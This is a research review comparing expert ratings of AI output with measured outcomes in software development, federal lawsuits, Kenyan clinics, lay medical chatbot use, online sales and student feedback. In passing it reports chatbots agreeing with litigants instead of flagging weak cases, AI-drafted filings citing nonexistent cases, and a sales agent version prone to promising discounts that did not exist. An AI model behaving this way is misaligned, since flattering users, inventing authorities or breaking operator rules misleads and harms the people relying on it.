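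Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects and the AI's unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers called their evidence on causes speculative and warned that later models might speed up the same developers.

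The trial had only 16 developers, so the measured slowdown was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, estimates that if the true effect varied between settings as much as effects do in medicine and economics, repeated trials could find developers taking anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more. On that view, experts who forecast large time savings were wrong about this trial but could have been right about another one with the same tools.

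METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers now took 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers both results unreliable because the developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged others from joining. METR believes the true speedup was probably larger than the trial showed.

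The economists and AI researchers were still wrong despite these later results, because they were predicting the outcome of one trial of early-2025 tools. But anyone who used that trial to forecast that AI would keep slowing programmers down would also have been wrong.

METR has since tried other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers conducted between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR (2026) also asked how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents gave values of at least ten times on two or more questions. METR was able to review the public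 work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

A newer pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem of developers choosing their own tasks. Every participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster and was randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone in the pilot used AI, this measures only the gain from a better model.

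To study a whole company, METR has had to rely on evidence without a control group. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimates Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace by October 2026. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't easily check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

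### Expected and realized gains elsewhere

Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, argues that people who deploy AI systems regularly expect too much from them. He starts with METR's first trial and reports its numbers correctly, but he states as fact that time spent checking and fixing the AI's code caused the slowdown. Becker and colleagues were less certain of the cause.

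Lobentanzer's medical examples include AI scribes, which listen to a doctor's visit and draft the notes. Microsoft advertised that its scribe, DAX Copilot, saved five minutes per visit. He reports that in a randomized trial of 238 physicians at UCLA, DAX had no statistically significant effect on the time physicians spent on notes, while a competitor called Nabla reduced it by 9.5%. These results measure the effect of being offered a scribe. The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the effect of using one may have been larger. Microsoft's figure also referred to the whole visit, while the trial measured only the time spent on notes.

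Another study he cites is closer to METR's finding about the developers. Among 252 physicians who used a scribe, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation, but they were no more likely than the rest to have saved time by objective measures.

Two other examples are weaker evidence about forecasting. The software company Epic reported that its sepsis-detection model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and outside researchers later measured 0.63. Epic had measured its figure rather than predicting it, and the lower score at another hospital may have had nothing to do with optimism. IBM publicized 96% agreement between its Watson system and a panel of cancer doctors, while a Korean study found 49%, but the first figure was for lung cancer and the second was for colon cancer.

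People can also underestimate AI tools. According to Lobentanzer, freelancers in an early trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, finished a simple programming task 56% faster with it but guessed that they had gained about 35%. Recruiters likewise underestimated AI interviewers in a large hiring trial. Lobentanzer looked for the strongest evidence of a gap between expectations and results, so his review can't show how often expectations are right.

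### Forecasts and blind ratings

GDPval's graders compare work products and don't have to forecast anything, so lawyers' and economists' overconfidence in their forecasts isn't evidence that the graders choose badly. A housing lawyer might be very bad at predicting which tenants will keep their homes but still reliably notice when a draft answer leaves out a defense.

The forecast is made after the rating, when someone decides how to act on it. Suppose a legal aid director learns that lawyers would accept 90% of a tool's drafts, and decides to offer the tool because she expects it to prevent evictions. She has forecast every step between the draft and the court's judgment, probably without putting a number on any of them. Blinding the raters does not improve her forecast. In most of these studies, people in her position expected better results than the trials found.

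Some ratings also contain a forecast. When GDPval's experts said that some of GPT-5's work would have been catastrophic in real life, they were predicting what would happen if someone relied on it. A lawyer can check a filing deadline against the statute, but if she marks a draft unacceptable because she expects a judge to reject it, she is making the kind of forecast that Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues found to be poorly calibrated.

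Asking users afterward whether the tool helped wouldn't settle the matter either, since METR's developers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. A director who plans a field trial can at least write down her forecast for each step before the results arrive. If the trial finds no effect, she can see which of her assumptions failed, and colleagues who shared them will find it harder to claim they had expected the result.

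## Court outcomes since litigants began using AI

People have used chatbots in their legal disputes since late 2022, but nobody assigned the chatbots at random, so court records can show whether results have changed since then but not whether AI caused the change. In US federal courts, many more people now sue without a lawyer, and they win about as rarely as before.

### More people suing without a lawyer

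Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For most of that time, about 11% of cases had a party without a lawyer, but the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of cases with an unrepresented party rose from an average of 23,210 a year through 2022 to 41,490, while the number of cases with lawyers hardly changed.

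The pattern of growth in self-represented litigation is consistent with drafting becoming easier. The growth came almost entirely from plaintiffs, whose numbers roughly doubled, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where a plaintiff's main task is to write a clear account of the facts, and was nearly absent from patent and securities fraud cases.

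Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI caused the rise, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. One is household debt, since people who fall behind on their bills get sued and can't afford a lawyer. But that would increase the number of self-represented defendants, which has fallen. Another is that federal agencies have cut back on enforcing consumer and civil rights law, so people have to sue for themselves. This may explain part of the jump in 2025, but the share had already risen to 14.5% in 2024.

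### How researchers detect AI text

Shah and Levy also looked for AI-written text in the complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. They drew 200 complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged 1.0% of the complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026.

Almost all of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 predate ChatGPT, so they can be used to check how often Pangram raises false alarms. It flagged one of them. Even allowing for chance, its false alarm rate on such documents is probably below 0.7%. A rate of 0.7% would account for one or two of the 36 complaints it flagged in 2026. The sample has only 200 complaints from that year, so the true share could still be anywhere from about 13% to 24%.

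Georgetown Law's response objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram's accuracy did not include legal text. The 800 older complaints largely address this objection. Lawyers probably wrote most of them, however, so they are weaker evidence against another objection, that detectors tend to flag text by people who write English as a second language. Missed AI text may be a larger problem than false alarms. The response cites a study in which paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. Detectors also cannot identify advice a litigant got from a chatbot before writing the complaint herself.

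The sample includes lawyers' complaints, so the 18% is not the share of self-represented people who use AI. It also may not apply to state courts, which handle evictions and most other civil cases. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of 2026 civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties.

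### Results before and after

Recent cases are hard to compare with older ones because only the quick recent cases have finished. If half of all cases took 6 months and half took 18, every finished case filed in the past year would be a 6-month case, and the courts would appear to have sped up. Shah and Levy therefore included only cases filed at least 180 days before their data ended, and counted only outcomes reached within 180 days of filing. This makes the years comparable, but it leaves out the outcomes of slower cases, probably including most of those that go to trial.

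| Result for the self-represented party within 180 days | Before AI | Since AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | under 1% | under 1% |

Georgetown Law's response suggests the fall in losses and the rise in settlements may be signs of improvement. But a dismissal is usually a defeat for the plaintiff too, and dismissals and losses together fell only from 79% to 76%. Settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900 because there were many more cases. The figures don't show what those settlements were worth.

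### Complaints that look AI-written

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared the results of complaints that looked AI-written with those of other complaints from the same period. ("Pro se" is the legal term for representing oneself.) The table shows how this study differs from Shah and Levy's.

| | Shah and Levy | Cohen-Sasson |
|---|---|---|
| Federal civil cases | 4.5 million, from 2005 | 2.8 million, from 2008 |
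| Self-represented people counted | Plaintiffs and defendants | Plaintiffs |
| Their share before AI | About 11% | 11.33% |
| Their share since AI | 16.8% in fiscal 2025 | 16.94% on average since ChatGPT's release |
| Complaints checked for AI text | 1,600, including lawyers' | 12,842, all self-represented, in two areas of law |
| Share that looked AI-written | 18.0% in early 2026 | 13.9% since ChatGPT's release |

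The two figures of about 17% match partly by coincidence, since one covers a single year and the other is an average over nearly three years. In the last quarter of Cohen-Sasson's data, the share was 22.3%.

Cohen-Sasson built his own measure of AI writing from three features of style: sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. He flagged complaints that scored high on the three combined. Some people wrote that way before ChatGPT, so he subtracted the share of older complaints that his measure flagged. The difference was 13.9 percentage points among complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely and 4.3 points among those on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI prose.

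Subtraction corrects the total but doesn't identify which complaints are false alarms. In his main comparison of results, 406 of 2,317 complaints (17.5%) were flagged. If the true share there was also 13.9%, about a fifth of the flagged complaints were written without AI.

Judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases and 53.6% of the others. The flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others, so a rater who took citations as a mark of quality would have preferred the flagged group despite its higher dismissal rate.

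Part of the gap in dismissals may come from timing. The comparison includes only finished cases, and the share of flagged complaints rose throughout the period, so the flagged cases tend to be newer. Slower flagged cases have had less time to finish, so quick dismissals make up a larger share of the flagged cases counted. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that unfinished cases could distort his results, but he did not apply a cutoff like Shah and Levy's 180 days.

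The evidence on wins is much weaker. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* cites win rates of 6.4% for flagged complaints and 8.4% for the others as one sign that AI-drafted cases are doing worse. Those percentages come from about 3 wins in 47 judgments and 28 in 333, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may add citations without adding the specific facts that federal judges look for. He also thinks AI may have removed two filters that used to stop weak cases. The work of writing a complaint put people off, and a lawyer might have told them their case was poor, whereas chatbots tend to agree with their users. His data can't separate these explanations. If the gap in dismissals comes mainly from losing these filters, it is a selection effect, like those in the older comparisons of people with and without lawyers.

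### What judges have noticed

Some judges say that filings have improved. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, told Kim for *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) that she is seeing "better-drafted pleadings". She works through AI-drafted motions faster than ones litigants write themselves, although she has to watch for invented cases. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) reports that Vera Scanlon, a chief magistrate judge in New York, has also seen better pleadings and more informed responses to motions to dismiss. But she recalled a brief that seemed to make sense until she found that its cited cases did not exist. In Minnesota, Judge Patrick Schiltz complained, when dismissing one self-represented litigant's suit, about litigants who "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court".

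These are expert ratings, but they aren't blind, since Braswell says she can recognize AI prose. They are more relevant than a panel's opinion because they come from people who handle the cases. Braswell expects that she can probably help a litigant more when she understands the argument better. If that happens often, it has not visibly changed the overall results.

One reason may be that a lawsuit involves much more than drafting, as Levy told Kim. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California, described a plaintiff who slipped in a store and asked for $700,000 to settle, far more than the case was worth. The plaintiff apparently got the figure from ChatGPT.

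### How a benefit could stay hidden

AI may be helping litigants despite the flat results, because the cases have changed along with the tools. In an example with invented numbers, plaintiffs have either strong or weak cases, and AI raises the chance of recovering money by 5 percentage points for both. It also makes suing easier, which brings in many new plaintiffs, most with weak cases.

| | Cases before AI | Recovered money | Cases with AI | Recovered money |
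|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 500 | 200 (40%) | 600 | 270 (45%) |
| Weak | 500 | 50 (10%) | 1,200 | 180 (15%) |
| All | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 1,800 | 450 (25%) |

The overall rate stays at 25% because two-thirds of the cases are now weak, up from half. With the old mix, it would have risen to 30%. A change in the mix can also hide harm, if AI worsens outcomes in both kinds of case but brings in mostly strong ones.

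Court databases record such things as the type of case and the district, but not the strength of each case, so analysts can't use them to compare cases of equal strength. Shah and Levy take the stable results as a sign that the quality of cases has not changed much, but that follows only if AI makes little difference to how a given case turns out. The results alone can't show that AI makes little difference either, because that conclusion assumes the quality of cases has not changed.

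Some evidence suggests that the plaintiffs have changed. Cohen-Sasson found that 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared earlier in his sample, compared with 70% of the other complaints. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42% to 36%. Neither figure shows whether the new cases are weaker.

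AI could also help the litigants who use it without noticeably changing overall outcomes. If 14% of self-represented plaintiffs used AI and it raised their chance of a settlement by 5 percentage points, the overall settlement rate for self-represented plaintiffs would rise by 0.7 points.

Opponents have AI too. By the spring of 2025, docket entries (motions, responses, orders and so on) per case in the first 180 days had risen by 38% in self-represented cases and by 23% in cases with lawyers. Shah and Levy think the rise in cases with lawyers may be because lawyers also use AI. If both sides draft better, a plaintiff with AI may do no better than plaintiffs did in 2019 but still do better than she would today without it, and a comparison with 2019 can't show that benefit.

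People who would otherwise have given up may also benefit from being able to sue. Nan Zhong, a software manager who sued several universities over his son's rejection, told Law360 Pulse that he had approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations without finding one to take the cases. He used AI instead, and has partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them. Cohen-Sasson adds that a hearing can matter to people even if they lose, and that more cases will produce more wins if the win rate stays the same.

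Suing also has costs. The federal filing fee is $405, and an Oklahoma magistrate judge fined one self-represented plaintiff $500 after his AI-assisted motion cited fictitious cases, Bloomberg Government reports. An Ohio defense lawyer told Law360 Pulse that one plaintiff filed five or six very long complaints, apparently written with AI, before the court threw out her case. He thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer, but many people who sue alone can't get one.

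### Disputes that never reach a court

Court records also omit people who use a chatbot but never file a case. In the UK, the legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026. According to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those, about one in six, had used a chatbot for help with it. Use was highest among people aged 18 to 24, at 26%.

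The researchers also collected conversations from 77 of the users. Many asked about their rights or wanted a letter drafted, but others wanted help that a text detector run on court files would miss. One asked for a script for a phone call with a bailiff. Another pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". Several were frightened and wanted reassurance.

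Only 6% of the AI users relied on AI alone. AI users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, and were more likely to be young, male and employed. They were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (34% compared with 45%) but somewhat more likely to have gone to an advice charity or helpline. If AI users were found to have resolved their disputes more often, their other sources of help or their own persistence could explain it.

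The survey has no results to compare. JUSTICE did not assess the quality of the chatbots' answers or what happened to people who acted on them. It leaves both to later research, starting with follow-up interviews. The interviews may show how people used the advice, but not how their disputes would have ended without it. The survey recruited through an online panel, so it probably overstates chatbot use among people who are rarely online. The 77 people who shared conversations also chose which ones to share.

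Court statistics for England and Wales don't show how AI use has affected outcomes. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) notes that county court claims rose by 30% between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2025, but warns that the rise only correlates with AI use and that the courts were also recovering from the pandemic.

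## Studies that measured both the quality of AI output and its results

A few randomized studies have measured both output quality and outcomes for the same AI system. They are an online experiment and studies in Kenyan clinics, on commercial websites and in a university course. None of them concerns legal help. Benchmarks such as GDPval collect only expert ratings, and court records show outcomes without ratings or a control group.

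### AI Consult in Nairobi

Patients at Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice, rather than a doctor. Penda built a tool called AI Consult that uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to review the patient's record as the officer types. A green mark means the tool found no problems, and a yellow one means it has advice. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it before continuing but can ignore the advice.

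*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on the tool's introduction between January and April 2025, covering nearly 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. Because it randomized clinicians rather than visits, a patient's group depended on which clinician she saw.

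To measure quality, 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing whether the clinician had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply that they saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

To measure outcomes, Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients have no recorded answer, and Korom and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

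In visits without AI Consult, the physicians found treatment errors more than half the time, yet about 96% of the patients who answered said they felt better within eight days. Many common illnesses clear up whatever the clinician does, and some errors, such as failing to arrange a follow-up, would take longer than eight days to matter. Because so many patients felt better without the tool, it had little room to improve the outcome Penda was measuring.

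The results don't show that the ratings were wrong, though. The share of patients not feeling better fell by about 12%, close to the 13% fall in treatment errors. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would have taken about 24,000 answers in each group, and the study had fewer than 8,000.

The ratings have other limitations. The physicians judged what the clinicians wrote, and by the end of the study clinicians with the tool were writing notes with a median length of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. So the largest improvement, a 32% drop in errors in taking the patient's history, may partly reflect better record-keeping. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

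Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the records. In the models' ratings, AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 19% to 22%, a larger effect than in the physicians' ratings. The models' ratings matched the physicians' slightly more often than the physicians' ratings matched one another, so the models were good raters by the usual test. But the researchers acknowledge that an AI rater may favor records that a similar AI has already checked.

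One result suggests that patients' behavior can be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Of the patients whom the physicians judged to have received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% looked for care elsewhere afterward, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. The first group may have been satisfied because they got the antibiotic they wanted. The researchers thought of this comparison only after the study, and the two groups may have had different illnesses. Still, a clinic that counted only return visits and outside care could end up rewarding bad prescribing.

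The results also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, clinicians with access left red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues without it would have, and the fall in treatment errors was too small to distinguish from chance. Penda then sped up the software, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. A rating of AI Consult's advice alone would have been much the same in both periods.

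### The randomized trial that followed

A second group of researchers tested AI Consult in a registered trial between April and July 2025, with funding from the Gates Foundation. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and the officers saw 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

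The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants who didn't know which group patients were in phoned them on days 3 and 14. Six Kenyan family physicians, who also didn't know the groups, then decided which events counted as treatment failures. The outcome therefore depended partly on expert judgment, but the physicians were judging what had happened to patients rather than the quality of the notes.

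The same panel reviewed 2,000 visits for quality. It gave higher ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the tool, with the odds of a better rating about 1.7 times as high for all three. Agweyu and colleagues say the panel did not know which group a patient was in when it judged treatment failures, but they do not say whether this was also true for the quality ratings.

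| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalized or died | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

In the raw figures, treatment failed for slightly more patients with the tool than without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The result probably reversed because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group. If failures were more common at clinics like that, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. In the earlier study, visits were also spread unevenly, even though Penda randomized clinicians within each clinic. Adjusting for the clinic there hardly changed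 the estimates for diagnostic and treatment errors.

Neither version of the result is statistically significant. The adjusted estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to 1 more. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which was a large effect to expect from a tool that reminds clinicians of things they might have missed. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take more than 30,000 patients. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

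Some of the tool's good advice also went unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. The officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

More surprisingly, despite the higher ratings for treatment plans, the tool made no detectable difference to whether feverish patients got the right antibiotic treatment, whether adults with high blood pressure got a diagnosis or treatment, or whether malnourished children saw a nutritionist. Some of these groups were small, with only 315 patients in the antibiotic comparison, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement. The panel's ratings may also partly reflect how well the officers explained their plans.

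The trial did find a small saving. Patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, while the AI cost about 4 cents per patient. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the main results, so it needs confirming.

The trial appeared on June 26, 2026. NIHR Birmingham BRC, one of the research centers involved, announced it under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The headline is based on the ratings, while the finding that patients' short-term outcomes did not change significantly is in the text. Someone who read only the headline would probably assume that patients had benefited.

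Clinicians can point to patients who benefited. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she said. Her account is believable, and a 14-day trial could easily miss a benefit like this, since the condition is rare and the consequences of missing it may take months to appear. Agweyu and colleagues say a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays. But Njeri can't know whether another clinician would have heard the infant's heart murmur at the next visit, and clinicians' stories about what the tool caught don't include the times it distracted someone.

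### People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms

The officers in Nairobi had some medical training to help them judge the AI's advice. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested what happens when members of the public use a chatbot. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten. Each participant had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three AI models or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use.

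| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people using the models did no better than the control group on either measure. The size of the gap between the quality of the models' output and users' results depends on which kind of quality raters judge. The models were excellent at naming conditions but only moderately good at recommending what to do, and the recommendation matters most to someone deciding whether to go to a hospital.

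Transcripts suggested that participants left out symptoms the model needed to know and sometimes failed to pick out the right condition when the model mentioned it among several. The letter in the Stanford course that omitted a tenant's support animal is a similar failure. A test in which another AI played the patient did not reveal the problem, so the cheapest way of checking a chatbot before release would have given false reassurance.

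The participants weren't ill but worked from written descriptions of imaginary patients, and the study measured their decisions rather than their health, so it was not a field trial. A person with real chest pain may describe it more fully than these participants did. The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all date from spring 2024. More medical knowledge would probably not have helped much, since they could already name the conditions. A newer model that asked about missing symptoms and ended with one clear recommendation might do better.

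A much larger trial in China randomly assigned people to use DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, or an ordinary search engine. Its registration, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, records 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025. According to Veeva's copy of the registration, the researchers planned to compare participants' diagnoses and decisions with their own first guesses, with the model's answers alone and with doctors' decisions. These comparisons would show whether the gap Bean and colleagues found also exists elsewhere, though this trial also relied on written cases and a model that is now well over a year old.

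### A sales agent on 100 websites

An online shop can measure outcomes within days and has far more customers than a clinic has patients. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), by Benjamin Tannenbaum, compares benchmark scores for Javo, an AI sales agent, with its results on 100 commercial websites between May and September 2026. Tannenbaum, the paper's only author, runs the company that trained and sells Javo. He states that the study was not registered and had no independent statistical review or outside ethics approval. Many of the websites came from his business contacts.

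The quality measure was SalesLLM, a benchmark in which an AI plays the customer in 805 conversations. Automated judges score how well the agent sold and how likely the customer seemed to buy, on a scale from 0 to 10. Three people rescored 500 conversations without knowing who the seller was, and their scores correlated with the automated ones at 0.82.

In the field trial, software randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to see no agent, Javo, or an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On 20 of the sites, some visitors instead got the shop's usual chat with a human employee. Tannenbaum chose GPT-5.2 because it scored highest on the benchmark among the leading general-purpose models available in April 2026. Both AI agents had the same chat window, opening message, product data and basic instructions, and both told visitors they were AI.

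| Comparison | Benchmark score | Field result for Javo |
|---|---|---|
| Javo and the best general-purpose model | 7.01 and 6.21 | 21.6% more of the visitors who chatted went on to buy, book or become a lead |
| Javo and human sellers | 7.01 and 6.13 to 6.88 | 11.26% of those who chatted did so, compared with 11.20% |
| Javo and no agent | None | 10.0% more revenue per visitor |

The benchmark correctly ranked Javo above its AI rival but was less accurate in comparing it with human sellers. On the benchmark, Javo's lead over sellers with one to three years' experience was slightly larger than its lead over the best general-purpose model, but in the field it only matched the shops' own staff, who had typically worked there for about two years. The comparison is inexact because the benchmark used freelance sellers and others who had to work from a product sheet, while the shops' employees knew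 their stock. Visitors were also less likely to open the human chat, so those who did may have been more inclined to buy.

Tannenbaum does not report how the GPT-5.2 agent compared with no agent, but his other figures allow a rough estimate. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent and by 16.9% compared with GPT-5.2. Dividing one by the other gives

1.100 / 1.169 ≈ 0.94

If that is right, the GPT-5.2 agent lowered revenue by about 6%. The two figures come from partly different sets of visitors, and both are uncertain, so the true effect could be close to zero. But GPT-5.2 scored highest of the general-purpose models on the benchmark, about as well as a human with one to three years' experience. A shop owner would not have guessed from that score that the agent might be worth nothing, because the benchmark doesn't score agents on leaving customers alone.

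The 16.9% gain in revenue across the whole site is hard to explain. Only about 8% of visitors chatted, and the two AI agents did not differ until a visitor sent a message. A 21.6% gain in buyers among those who chatted could raise total revenue by 16.9% only if they accounted for about 78% of it, or if Javo also sold them much larger orders. Tannenbaum's planning assumptions imply that they would make about 29% of purchases, and he had expected total revenue to rise by 1% to 4%. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, but an independent analyst ought to look into it before anyone relies on the number.

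Ratings of the conversations with real customers matched the sales results better than the benchmark did. The benchmark used an artificial customer. An AI model coded the transcripts for good sales practice, and its coding agreed reasonably well with people's coding of a sample. Javo asked what the customer needed before recommending something in 82% of conversations, compared with 81% for human staff and 61% for GPT-5.2. The rates for resolving customers' objections were 60%, 57% and 39%, respectively.

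A version of Javo that had not been trained to follow the shops' rules scored slightly higher on the benchmark, at 7.13, than the released version. On a separate test of following store policy, it got 58% of tasks right, compared with 73% for the released version. A developer who looked only at the sales score would have chosen the version more likely to break store policy, for example by promising a discount that didn't exist.

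### Drafts of feedback for students

*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that Princeton researchers ran in a machine learning course in the autumn of 2025, with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students. The teaching assistants graded homework and could add written comments, though few had done so in the past. For a randomly chosen subset of 2,828 answers, software showed them a comment drafted by OpenAI's o4-mini after they had entered the grade. They could send the draft, edit it or ignore it.

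Three experts on the course then compared 105 pairs of comments that students had received. Each pair had one comment written with an AI draft available and one written without, on answers to the same question with the same score. The experts did not know which was which. They preferred the comment written with a draft available in 61.9% of pairs and the other in 3.8%, and had no preference in the rest. Most preferences were mild, and the usual reason for a preference was that the comment was more specific.

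The students found the comments about equally useful with and without drafts, giving them average ratings of 3.48 and 3.47 on a five-point scale. The estimated difference was −0.01, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.12, so even a modest improvement in their opinion is unlikely. But only 468 comments were rated, and the students who rated them may not be typical.

The experts may have noticed improvements that students don't care about, or the students may have been poor judges of what would help them. The study can't settle this because it did not measure whether anyone learned more. The students' ratings, like the experts', are opinions about the work product rather than measurements of an outcome.

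Both sets of ratings also leave out the drafts' largest effect, which was that more students got a comment. Assistants commented on about 32% of answers when they had a draft and 22% when they didn't. The experts compared only answers where both students had received a comment, and the students could rate only comments they had received. A lawyer's rating of a tenant's legal answer similarly leaves out the value of having filed one.

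The extra comments took the assistants about 10 more seconds per answer, averaged over all answers with drafts. The assistants also used the drafts less as the semester went on. In the first assignment, 60% of the comments they wrote with a draft available used it, compared with 34% in the last. Neither a one-time rating of the drafts nor a field trial of only a week or two would have shown this decline.

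### When ratings and results agreed

Javo's advantage over GPT-5.2 is the only clear case in these studies where a better score went with a better outcome. Such a match is unusually easy to detect in online sales, partly because customers decide during the conversation or soon after it. On the sites with human chat, about one in nine people who chatted with Javo bought, booked or became a lead, and across all the sites more than 900,000 people chatted with one of the two AI agents. At Penda's clinics in Nairobi, only about one patient in fifty failed treatment, for reasons that often had nothing to do with the clinician. The same relationship between quality and outcome would be much harder to detect there, so the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that Penda's ratings were misleading.

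It also matters whose work the raters judged. Bean and colleagues' models scored 94.9% on their own, but that score was almost no guide to how well people would do with them. At Penda, physicians rated the decisions that clinicians made after seeing the AI's advice, so any advice the clinicians ignored or misunderstood lowered the score. A legal aid office testing a drafting tool could do the same by having lawyers rate the answers that tenants file, including blank ones, instead of the drafts that the tool produces for a test case. Those ratings would still not measure how the judge and the landlord respond, but they would cover how people use the tool, which is the step where the chatbots in Bean and colleagues' study failed.

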